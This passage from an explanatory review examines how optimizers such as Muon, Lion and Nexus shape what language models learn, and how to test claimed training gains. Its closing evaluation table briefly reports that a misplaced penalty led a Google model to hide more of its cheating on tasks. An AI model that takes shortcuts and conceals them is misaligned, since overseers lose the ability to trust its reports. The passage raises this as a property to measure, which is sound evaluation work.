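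A reader who knew the data contained many rare facts could have predicted the direction of this effect from the update rule. But Wang and colleagues analyzed the rule to explain Muon's speed, which people had already measured.

### Strong features first or all at once

Equal treatment can also be harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) starts from the known result that simple linear networks trained with gradient descent learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. This is a simplicity bias, because the model passes through simple solutions before complicated ones. In a two-layer network with small starting weights, the time to learn a pattern of strength s is proportional to 1/s, so a pattern nine times as strong takes a ninth of the time.

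With a simplified Muon, all patterns grow at the same speed. Each of the two layers only has to grow to about √s, so the weaker pattern now finishes first, in a third of the time the stronger one takes.

To see whether this matters in a nonlinear network, the researchers added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different place for each digit. A network could then identify the digit by its shape or by the pixel's position. They tested the trained networks on images in which the shape and the pixel indicated different digits. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the network mostly followed the shape. With Muon, it started using the pixel earlier in training and ended up following it more than the shape.

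The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel brighter. The pixel was then the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first, and Muon's tendency to learn features more evenly became an advantage. One can therefore predict this tendency from the update rule, but whether it helps depends on which feature in the data is misleading.

Another experiment trained a linear network with SGD and with the simplified Muon. The network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all representing the same four numbers, and it saw only 14 of the 49 possible pairings during training. Both optimizers fitted these pairings perfectly, so a reviewer could not have told the two trained networks apart by training loss alone. But only the SGD network gave correct answers for the other 35 pairings. It had learned a shared internal code for the four numbers, while the other network had memorized each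 pairing separately.

Something similar happened with two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. They learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On steps of −2, the SGD-trained model did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the Muon-trained model did poorly.

The theory came before these experiments, so their results support it more convincingly than if it had been fitted to them afterwards. But the main comparison is with SGD, which nobody has managed to use well for large language models. The experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues therefore give little evidence about what would change if a laboratory replaced AdamW with Muon.

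A later comparison that includes Adam is more favorable to Muon. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two image classifiers and two language models with up to 354 million parameters. They gave each optimizer the same amount of training and tuned its learning rate separately. The Muon models did best on average when the test images were blurred or noisy and when the text contained typing errors. They also did at least as well as the others after being adapted to new tasks.

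These experiments matched the training budget, not the loss. The paper compares optimizers at equal loss only in a theorem about a one-layer classifier. According to the theorem, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam whenever their losses are equal. The margin is how far the correct answer's score is above the next highest score, and two models with the same loss can have different margins. For example, a model that scores "beagle" 2 points above both "retriever" and "truck" has a loss of 0.24. So does a model that scores it 1.5 points above "retriever" and 3 above "truck", but a smaller disturbance would make the second model mistake the beagle for a retriever. In one of the image classifiers, the margin at the last layer was 3.29 with Muon and 3.13 with Adam, a difference of 5%.

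Ruan et al. and Dragutinović et al. can both be right. A wide range of features is useful if the next task needs some that the previous one hardly used, and a single shared rule is better if the test extends a pattern in the training data. Reviewers can't tell from the code which situation a model will face.

### Memorization and forgetting

The pairing experiment suggests that Muon makes memorizing easier. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tested this in language models by mixing ordinary text with text whose tokens they had shuffled. Shuffled text has no grammar to learn, so a model can only memorize it. They then gave the trained models 128 tokens from a passage and checked whether they continued it exactly:

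| | Muon | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled text, next token | 65.0% | 55.8% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary text, next token | 88.9% | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| Ordinary text, next 16 tokens | 25.4% | 29.7% | 40.8% |
| Final training loss | 1.143 | 1.440 | 2.310 |

Muon had the highest accuracy on shuffled text, and its accuracy started to rise earliest. This alone is weak evidence that the optimizers teach different things, because Muon also reached a much lower loss, and any model that trains further will memorize more. But Muon did worst on ordinary text despite having the lowest loss, which is harder to explain by longer training. This suggests that the choice of optimizer affected how much of a model's progress came on each kind of text, though a comparison at equal loss would be more convincing.

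The researchers ran this experiment to explain an earlier, disappointing result. They had pretrained one small GPT-2 model with Muon and another with AdamW, then fine-tuned each with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a much lower loss on math text. Afterwards, it had lost that advantage and was slightly worse than the AdamW model. The researchers suspected that Muon's updates, which spread over all directions of a matrix, encourage memorization when there is little data. They drew this explanation from the update rule only after they had measured the result.

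The same paper reports that a model forgets less if fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. Liu, Wang and Zhang fine-tuned the two GPT-2 models on instructions, math and code. They measured learning by the loss on the new task and forgetting by the loss on the original web text. For each optimizer, they tried a range of learning rates and evaluated the model partway through training. This let them compare forgetting at the same new-task loss. For both models and all three tasks, the pretraining optimizer gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

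AdamW also caused the least forgetting in the larger Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with an Adam-type optimizer. The researchers could not test a Muon-pretrained model of that size because they knew of no suitable open one.

Others have found the same mismatch, but it can be small. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity to 71.0% of the starting value with Adam and to 71.9% with Muon, averaged over three runs. With LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, the gap was 0.2 percentage points.

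This effect was unexpected, and theory explained it later. Liu and colleagues found that models trained with AdamW have fewer large internal signals at any one time. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that updates from the same family of optimizers disturb such a model least. They count Lion in AdamW's family and suggest it for fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW. A reviewer couldn't have seen this from Lion's code alone, because the amount of forgetting depends on how the model was pretrained.

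### The case for choosing optimizers by their solutions

Pascanu and colleagues argue that the field should expect such effects and make use of them. A neural network's loss has many low points, and optimizers that take different paths can end at different ones. If the loss were shaped like a simple bowl, every working optimizer would end up at the bottom and only speed would matter. Pascanu and colleagues think researchers have paid little attention to which low point an optimizer reaches because large networks usually train well and people came to treat all good solutions as equivalent.

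They also argue that a network's design limits which functions it can represent, and that the optimizer further limits which of those training will reach. Some recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but gradient-based training may never find the weights for a particular one.

One of their examples is an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size, so that small weights hardly move. In the two-weight model, if both weights start at 0.01 and the power is 1, training ends at about w₁ = 0.07 and w₂ = 0.47, close to the solution that uses only one weight. In a large network, the same rule leaves many weights near zero, which developers can delete with little loss of quality. This sparsity follows from the update rule, which comes from a method designed to produce it.

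Pascanu and colleagues compared Adam with Shampoo, an older optimizer that also works on whole matrices. They trained a small network on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not close the gap. The researchers had expected this because Shampoo accounts for how weights affect each other, which should avoid wasted movement and keep the network's internal representations compact. In a related test, the representations did occupy fewer dimensions with Shampoo than with Adam.

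That result is hard to reconcile with the Muon studies. If Shampoo used only the current gradient, its update would be the same orthogonalized matrix as Muon's. But Ruan and colleagues found that Muon's representations occupy more dimensions than Adam's. Both findings can be correct, because the tasks and networks were different and Shampoo accumulates information over many steps. Still, they show that a general idea about the update rule doesn't reliably predict the shape of a solution.

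Networks with different weights can also behave the same way. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained small networks on handwritten digits with SGD and with a method that also uses the curvature of the loss, and kept 48 solutions from each. When they stopped training at the lowest test loss, the two methods reached comparable losses, but in three of four network types the loss barriers were higher between curvature-based solutions than between SGD solutions. This is good evidence that the methods reach different regions but weak evidence that the networks do different things, because a network can compute exactly the same function after its hidden units swap places.

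Pascanu and colleagues discuss two objections to their position. The first objection is that developers could get the same effect by rewriting the model instead of the optimizer. The researchers accept this, but point out that someone who fine-tunes an existing model can't easily change its design and can still choose the optimizer. The second is that models should learn from data without built-in preferences. They reply that every optimizer has preferences, so developers may as well know what they are.

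### Tuning, scale and equal loss

A more practical objection is that the differences come from poor tuning. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) estimates that picking a setting at random from a fixed list, instead of using the best one, makes the validation curve 13.7% worse for Muon and 7.5% worse for AdamW. A difference between two carelessly tuned models may therefore have little to do with their update rules. Studies also disagree about the size of Muon's advantage. Wang and colleagues report web-text losses of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam after 10,000 steps, while Liu and colleagues report 2.97 and 3.01 for models of similar size. The datasets and the length of training differ, but the first gap is about nine times the second, which suggests that Adam's settings in the first experiment may have been far from the best.

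The differences may also shrink with scale, as Lion's lead over Adafactor did. Google's researchers noted that Lion had little or no advantage in several tasks with very large, high-quality datasets. Most of the experiments with Muon used models with fewer than 400 million parameters, so they can't show whether the differences shrink in much larger models.

The strongest version of the opposing view is that a model's loss predicts nearly everything else about it. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that pretraining data had the largest effect on how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on others, while optimizer settings had little or no effect. If that also holds for a change from AdamW to Muon, two models with the same pretraining loss should have about the same loss on every other dataset.

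The two GPT-2 models from Liu and colleagues don't fit this well. Their pretraining losses were only 0.036 apart, but their losses on other text before fine-tuning were much further apart:

| Text | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (pretraining) | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Instructions | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Math | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
| Code | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

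Only a very steep relationship would turn a gap of 0.036 into one of 0.310. But one pair of small models is not much evidence, and the unusual format of the new texts may account for part of the gap.

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a true test at equal loss. Its method changes the gradient that AdamW receives. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of several batches at the same weights. Nexus instead takes a small step after each batch on a copy of the model, then passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient.

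The effect of this change follows from the code. Suppose there are two batches with gradients g₁ and g₂, and the copy takes plain gradient steps of size γ. After the first step, the second gradient is approximately g₂ − γH₂g₁, where H₂ describes how g₂ changes as the weights move. Averaged over both orders of the batches, the extra term is

−(γ/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)

The sum in the second bracket is the gradient of the dot product g₁·g₂. Because training subtracts the gradient, the extra term moves the weights toward places where the two batches' gradients point in more similar directions. Nexus also divides each gradient by its length, so only the directions matter.

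Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with and without this change:

| Model | Pretraining loss, AdamW | Pretraining loss, Nexus | Benchmark average, AdamW | Benchmark average, Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.826 | 1.826 | 21.9% | 23.6% |
| 3 billion | 1.606 | 1.602 | 37.1% | 40.3% |

The benchmark averages are noisy. More than half of the 3.2-point gain in the larger model comes from one set of grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose from 44% to 59%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Nexus gained 5.4 points with the smaller model and lost 3.2 with the larger one. With a very small γ, which hardly changed how well the gradients agreed, the average still rose by 1.1 points.

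The benchmark losses are more consistent. They were lower with Nexus on all eight benchmarks at both sizes, by about 0.03 on average. This is good evidence that two models with the same pretraining loss can differ in what they learned. A reader could have worked out from the code that Nexus favors agreement between batches, but not that this would help so much with math.

Chen and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to Muon, which lowered the pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised the benchmark average by 2.3 points in their experiments. They attribute the benchmark improvement mainly to the lower loss. This is plausible, but they infer it from a comparison with Nexus rather than from Muon and AdamW models at the same loss. The GPT-2 figures are evidence against it, because a similar gap in pretraining loss came with far larger gaps elsewhere.

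## Whether the claimed gain can be predicted or reproduced

If experts could tell how well a new training method works by reading it, they should be able to predict its results before anyone runs it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this on 25 researchers who work on language processing. For each question, participants read descriptions, with no results included, of two methods with the same goal, such as two ways to make a model break its safety rules. They then predicted which method had performed better on more benchmarks in a published paper.

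Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on a pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. With so few pairs the standard error is about 7.5 points, so the researchers may have some skill, but not enough to replace an experiment. Counting only the researcher who did best on each topic raises the score to just 60%.

After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%). That is only seven more than the experts, but the model also got 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs right, which is a more reliable result. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Random guessing would score only 25%, rather than 50%, because an answer counted only if the model gave it again with the two methods in the opposite order.

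The trained model can't replace a reviewer, though, because it gives an answer without reasons, and a version trained to write out its reasoning first scored only 48%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that inexpensive fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models at this kind of prediction, but it includes too few experiments to show how useful these models would be for choosing which ideas to test.

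### Forecasting a run that has already started

An easier task is to predict the rest of a training run from its beginning. In November 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, published a test with 682 real runs. A forecaster saw the first 20% of a run, its settings, a description and excerpts of the training code, and predicted the curve at eight later points. The score for a single run is

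S = 1 − (forecast error) / (error from repeating the last observed value)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than repeating the last value scores 0. If the loss is 3.5 at the time of the forecast and averages 3.2 over the later points, repeating 3.5 gives an average error of 0.3. A forecast that scores 0.7 then has an average error of 0.09.

Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models with eight other methods. Some of the eight only extrapolate the curve and use no information about the experiment. Others are general forecasting models or predictors trained on past runs.

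| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On pretraining runs, the language models had little advantage over a method that saw only the curve. When the researchers added the description or the code on 200 runs, keeping the curve and the numerical settings fixed, the error changed by between −6% and +7%, with no consistent improvement. The text was rarely specific to one run, so this doesn't show that code is uninformative. But most of the forecasting skill came from the start of the curve, which a reviewer with only the code doesn't have.

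Forecasts were worst for failing runs, where a warning would be most useful. Shortly before a run failed, the best models ranked it as riskier than a healthy run about 73% of the time. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures, and it read the same measurement used to label many of them. Skill at predicting losses also didn't carry over to predicting rewards. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.65 on fine-tuning and −0.15 on reinforcement learning.

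Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to code review. They trained a model with 124 million parameters 72 times. In half the runs, a code change froze the embeddings from step 150, after the part of the loss curve that forecasters could see. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol read a description of the change and predicted which run in each pair would end with the lower loss. Both were right on all 36 pairs, while picking the run that was ahead was right on 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

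The 36 correct answers are less impressive than they sound, because all 36 pairs test the same change, at three learning rates, with two schedules and six random seeds. It's also easy to guess that freezing part of a model hurts. The estimate of the effect's size is better evidence, because it was only 16% too low. A new optimizer is harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance whether it will help, and the differences between good optimizers are often around 0.01. Zhao and colleagues also treat designs that nobody has run as future work.

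Letting agents open files, run code and search the literature improved forecasts only slightly. These agents cost two to 18 times as much as a single answer, and their scores rose by at most 0.11. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs, however, cut its error in predicting loss curves by 39%. With such records, it also picked the best change in a real set of experiments 61% of the time, compared with 46% without them. A laboratory that wants to predict how well a new component will perform should therefore keep good records of similar ones.

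### Why comparisons of optimizers mislead

Someone still has to run the comparison to check a claimed speedup. Papers often claim that a new optimizer trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They define the speedup as the amount of data AdamW needs to reach the new optimizer's loss, divided by the amount the new optimizer used. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no speedup was above 1.4, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were about 1.1.

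Most of the missing speedup came from badly tuned baselines. Wen, Hall and colleagues began each optimizer with settings like those its inventors had published. They changed one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and went on until nothing helped. Their results for AdamW on a model with 130 million parameters show how much one wrong setting can do. The best learning rate was 0.008. The standard amount of data is about 20 tokens per parameter, and with 1, 2, 4 and 8 times that amount, the losses were 3.529, 3.409, 3.322 and 3.262. A simple curve fits all four to within about 0.002:

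L = 3.119 + 0.41/√D

Here D is the amount of data as a multiple of the standard amount. At D = 1, AdamW's loss was 3.550 with a learning rate of 0.004, which is 0.021 higher than with 0.008. Suppose a researcher uses 0.004 for the AdamW baseline and presents AdamW with a learning rate of 0.008 as a new optimizer. Suppose also that the baseline's loss stays 0.021 too high at every D.

- The "new" optimizer reaches a loss of 3.529 at D = 1.
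- The baseline follows the curve 3.140 + 0.41/√D.
- It reaches 3.529 when √D = 0.41/0.389 = 1.054, so D = 1.11.
- The apparent speedup is 1.11.

Both optimizers are AdamW, yet the apparent speedup is as large as the real one Muon achieved at 1.2 billion parameters. If the baseline's loss were 0.12 too high, the apparent speedup would be 2. Mistakes of this size have happened. Several papers took a learning rate of 0.0006 from GPT-3's recipe, and Wen, Hall and colleagues found that tuning this one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Similarly, OPAL's lead on Amharic text shrank to 0.2% once AdamW had a better learning rate.

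Baseline learning rates probably err on the low side, because cautious researchers stay well away from rates high enough to make training fail. Doubling the best rate to 0.016 raised the loss by only 0.009, but at 0.032 the run failed, with a final loss of 7.781.

Giving Lion and AdamW the same settings doesn't make their comparison fair. Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one at a disadvantage.

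Even careful tuning can go wrong because of code outside the optimizer. The Sophia paper claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW, whose learning rate had been tuned. But the software didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. A reviewer who read only the code for the two optimizers would have missed this. With shuffled data, Wen, Hall and colleagues found no significant speedup for models below 0.5 billion parameters.

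Another common mistake is to compare runs before they end. A high learning rate makes the weights jitter, which raises the loss, and much of this excess disappears when the schedule lowers the rate. Optimizers differ in how much they gain from this, so their loss curves can cross late in training, sometimes more than once. A fair comparison uses only finished runs, each with a schedule planned for its length.

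Results from one model size can also mislead. Muon's speedup fell from about 1.4 for the smallest models to 1.1 for the largest. Wen, Hall and colleagues fitted an equation to their results and predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But their published constants give predicted losses of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. That gap of 0.002 is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits, 0.005 and 0.003, so the equation effectively predicts a tie. In the much larger models mentioned earlier, Muon matched or beat AdamW.

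The ranking of optimizers also depends on the amount of data. Muon did best with one to four times the standard amount, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix optimizer, overtook it at eight times.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models with up to 720 million parameters and ran into the same problems. In one test with a 583-million-parameter model, the ranking of AdamW and SOAP depended on default settings in popular software, including a weaker weight decay, an extra term in the loss, and a learning rate that ended at 10% of its peak instead of 1%. Someone who changes only the optimizer in such software may never notice that these settings decided the result.

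### Lion's claims and its later record

Google's researchers made their strongest claims for Lion on image tasks. They reported that it needed up to five times less pretraining compute for image classification and up to 2.3 times less compute to train an image generator. For language models, they claimed only that Lion performed similarly to Adam or better.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" also reports where its optimizer, Lion, didn't help. Besides the weak results on ResNets and strongly distorted images, and the equal perplexity of the language models, the researchers found no significant gain for the base model of a text-to-image system or for predicting masked words in C4, a large collection of web text. They also expected no advantage with batches below 64 examples.

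The later benchmarks fit the cautious part of this record. Wen, Hall and colleagues trained Lion and AdamW on mostly web text and measured the loss on C4. The table shows Lion's loss minus AdamW's, so a positive number means Lion did worse.

| Parameters | Standard data | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | +0.023 | 0.000 | +0.009 | −0.010 |
| 300 million | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
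| 520 million | −0.002 | +0.006 | +0.007 | +0.002 |

Lion was behind in nine of 12 comparisons, usually by very little. The researchers put its slowdown at 5% or less, although by the curve in the worked example, the first entry in the table corresponds to about 10%. In one of Zhao and colleagues' own sets of runs, changing only the random seed produced final losses with a standard deviation of 0.006. If the runs in the table were as noisy, most of the individual differences could be due to chance, and reliably confirming a gap of 0.006 would take about 16 runs per optimizer. Still, being behind in nine of the 12 comparisons suggests that Lion has a small disadvantage.

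Performing about as well as another optimizer can still be a good result for Lion because it uses less memory, but only training runs could show that it loses almost no quality.

In the experiments by Semenov and colleagues, Lion's rank depended much more on the setup:

| Setup | Lion compared with AdamW |
|---|---|
| 124 million parameters, batches of 131,000 tokens, short runs | Better |
| Same batches, long runs | Worse |
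| Same batches, long run with a longer warmup | Better |
| Batches of 262,000 tokens, long run | At least as good |
| 720 million parameters, batches of 1 million tokens | Worse |
| Mixture of experts, 520 million parameters, long run | Much worse |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Lion trailed AdamW with the usual 2,000 steps of warmup but beat it with 8,000 or 32,000. For the mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each token, the researchers reused the settings from a smaller model without retuning them, so this result may reflect those settings more than Lion itself.

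Lion works better with large batches, as Google's researchers had also seen, plausibly because its steps are all the same size. With small batches, the average gradient is often mostly noise, so many of those steps go in a random direction. A reader of the code could have guessed that larger batches would help, but not that doubling the batch from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens would be enough to close the gap to AdamW in a long run.

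The two benchmarks don't fully agree. Lion was about level with AdamW at 520 million parameters in Wen, Hall and colleagues' benchmark, but clearly behind at 720 million in Semenov and colleagues', even though Semenov's team had retuned Lion's learning rate for the larger model. Muon beat an optimizer called MARS in one study and lost to it in the other. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute this reversal mostly to batch size. Semenov's team tuned its small models most thoroughly with batches of at most about 100,000 tokens, while Wen and Hall's team never used fewer than 400,000. Both groups did careful work, so a reviewer shouldn't expect one ranking of optimizers to hold everywhere.

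Neither benchmark included images, where Lion's claimed gains are largest. Their text results support the claim that Lion is about as good as AdamW in some settings, but not that it is faster in general. *OmniOpt* (2026), a newer benchmark, also tests whether an optimizer's advantage carries over to longer texts and other architectures, and how sensitive the optimizer is to a poorly chosen learning rate.

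### Whether improvements found by agents last

An AI agent can try hundreds of changes, but usually only in short runs. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested how long the resulting improvements last. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra modified a program that trains a language model with about 50 million parameters. They could change the model and the training schedule as well as the optimizer. Each search had up to 100 experiments, each training a model for at most 10 minutes on one chip.

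Three of the agents' nine targets were to reach a quality of 1.05 bits per byte in the least time, with the fewest tokens, and with the fewest weight updates. The original program took 600 seconds to reach that quality, and the fastest program the agents found took 210.

The researchers then trained two winning programs for each of these three targets from scratch for 60 minutes, with no further search. The original program ended at 0.9295 bits per byte. The savings in the table show how much less time, data or updating each new program needed to reach its quality at 30 minutes.

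| Target of the search | Search method | Saving at 30 minutes | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Tokens | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Tokens | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |

All six programs were well ahead at 30 minutes and behind at 60. Chen, Ge and colleagues correctly stress that some advantages lasted four to five times as long as the runs in the search. But a developer who used any of these programs for a one-hour run would have got a worse model. This resembles the meta-overfitting in Lion's search, except that the problem appeared on longer runs instead of larger tasks.

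The learning-rate schedules explain much of the reversal. In GEAR's program, the learning rate had fallen to 2% of its peak after about 27 minutes, and in the AutoScientists program for the time target, it reached zero after about 24 minutes. The models could learn little after that.

The same schedules probably exaggerate the savings at 30 minutes. The new programs had nearly finished training by then, whereas the original was halfway through its run. The original improved from 0.9593 to 0.9295 in about its last 12 minutes, which suggests that its learning rate was still falling. A fairer comparison would use a version of the original with a schedule planned for 30 minutes, which might have matched some of the agents' programs.

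The ideas did better than the finished programs. In a further experiment, an agent received a library of ideas from the searches and looked for the combination that gave the best model after an hour of training. The result reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the original, with the same number of parameters. Its training loss was also 2.8% lower after the same amount of computation. But this program came from a new search with one-hour runs, so it shows that ideas from short runs can help a search that uses longer ones. It doesn't show that those ideas work unchanged in longer runs.

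These experiments changed the length of training but not the size of the model, and the searches used a single random seed, so they can't show whether the gains would survive in a model with billions of parameters. Forecasting can't replace running the larger experiment. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to predict how much further a single agent's search would improve its result, both did slightly worse than a forecast of no improvement.

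### What a successful reproduction establishes

A successful reproduction shows that the component improved an average score for the models, data, batch sizes and run lengths tested. Any gain claimed outside that range is an extrapolation. With Lion, a change in batch size or warmup has sometimes been enough to reverse the gain.

The average may also measure the wrong thing, since a real speedup in reducing loss may not improve a model's answers. At 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the standard data, Wen, Hall and colleagues got a lower loss with Muon than with AdamW, but the Muon model averaged 66.98% accuracy on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model averaged 67.15%.

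A reviewer should include the tested conditions in the finding. For example, the evidence supports saying that Lion comes within about 0.02 of AdamW's loss on web text for models with 130 to 520 million parameters, given careful tuning and batches of at least 400,000 tokens. It does not support the broader claim that Lion is as good as AdamW.

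## Comparing models trained with and without the component

Reproducing a component's gain shows how the component affects the loss. Finding its other effects requires training models with and without it and examining both.

### Pairs of runs

The basic experiment compares two training runs, one with the component and one without it. Both use the same model, data, starting weights and order of batches, but settings such as the learning rate are tuned separately for each run.

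Comparing one pair of models isn't enough, because runs that differ only in their random seed also produce different models. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model when both varied. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Either change alone produces nearly as much variation as both together, so even a small disturbance can lead to a different model.

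The reviewer should train the model with and without the component for each of several seeds. Differences among the runs without the component show how much results vary with the seed alone, and four such runs give six pairs to compare.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, used this design to test a constraint on weight matrices. It keeps the rows within each block of a matrix at right angles to each other. The table shows how much the constraint changed the validation loss of a 360-million-parameter model, in thousandths:

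| Rows per block | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −4.9 to +6.5 |
| 32 | +4.4 | +4.8 | +6.4 | +5.2 | +2.5 to +7.8 |

Blocks of 32 made the loss worse with every seed. With blocks of 8, a comparison using only the second seed would have shown an improvement. Hu and colleagues state the largest improvement that the interval still allows, here 0.0049, which is more useful than stating only "no significant difference". They also point out that two recent comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters ran each method only once.

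Using the same seed for both runs in a pair can cancel some of the noise. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline's benchmark average was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three seeds, while the gain from the new method was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. But pairing didn't help with the blocks of 8, where the three differences have a standard deviation of 2.3 thousandths, compared with about 1.7 thousandths for unpaired runs with the same spread. Changing the component can make the two runs diverge as if they had different seeds. Pairing takes no extra compute, but a reviewer shouldn't count on it to reduce the number of runs needed.

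### Matched steps and matched loss

Suppose AdamW follows the curve from the earlier tuning example, L = 3.119 + 0.41/√D, and a new optimizer reaches a loss of 3.509 at D = 1, which is 0.02 lower than AdamW's. At matched steps, both models have trained on the same text, but the new optimizer's model has lower loss and may reproduce more facts for that reason alone. To match that loss, AdamW needs √D = 0.41/0.390 = 1.051, or about 11% more data, so its model has trained on more text. If the new optimizer's model reproduces more rare facts in both comparisons, neither lower loss nor extra training text can explain the result.

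The longer AdamW run needs a learning-rate schedule planned for its length. Testing a new loss function also requires a common measure for both models, such as a fixed reward model's score for their answers, because a DPO loss of 0.6 isn't equivalent to a DiscoPOP loss of 0.6.

Models with the same loss may differ very little on ordinary text. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters with six optimizers, including Adam, Lion and Muon. After 10,000 steps, the smallest Muon model's loss was about 0.07 lower than the Adam model's on each of 20,480 validation batches, whether the batch was easy or hard. The researchers measured this agreement with a score that equals 1 if two models' losses differ by the same amount on every batch. For every optimizer compared with Adam, the score rose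 above 0.95 after about 2,000 steps, even in the worst of ten seeds. Training on scientific papers or code instead of web text kept it below 0.95, even when the optimizer was the same.

This is good evidence that data matters more than the optimizer, but the optimizer could still affect rare material. If the gap between two models varies randomly from batch to batch, that variation can be about a third as large as the variation in difficulty between batches and still give a score of 0.95. Averaging over batches also hides effects on rare tokens. If one token in 10,000 completes a rare fact, and an optimizer lowers the loss on those tokens by 1, the average falls by only 0.0001.

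The agreement was also weaker on code and scientific papers, where models vary more from seed to seed. Hu and colleagues' models trained with different seeds differed by only 0.0015 on the training corpus, but by 0.059 to 0.106 on code, proofs and papers. The reviewer therefore needs to compare pairs of seeds on every kind of text in the comparison.

Benchmark averages are often too coarse to show whether the component made a difference. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two models with 130 million parameters differed by 0.017 in validation loss, but their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%.

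### What to measure

The earlier steps of the review suggest which properties to test:

| Property | Measurement | Reason to suspect a change |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | How often answers with a stated probability of 80% are correct | Focal loss and DiscoPOP reward probabilities other than the true ones |
| Rare knowledge | Accuracy on facts, by how often they appear in the training data | Muon learned rare facts better than Adam |
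| Robustness | Loss of accuracy when inputs contain noise, typing errors or a misleading cue | Optimizers can favor different features |
| Memorization | How often the model continues training passages word for word | Muon did better than AdamW on shuffled text |
| Forgetting | Rise in loss on old text after fine-tuning, at equal loss on the new task | A change of optimizer increased forgetting |
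| Refusals | Share of harmful requests refused, and of harmless ones | DPO reduced refusals in two models |
| Honesty about shortcuts | Share of known cheating that the model admits | A misplaced penalty made a Google model hide more of it |

The refusal test must include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. To test honesty, the reviewer has to identify cheating from the solutions rather than from what the model says. The reviewer can, for example, set problems that have no honest solution, so that every apparent success is a shortcut.

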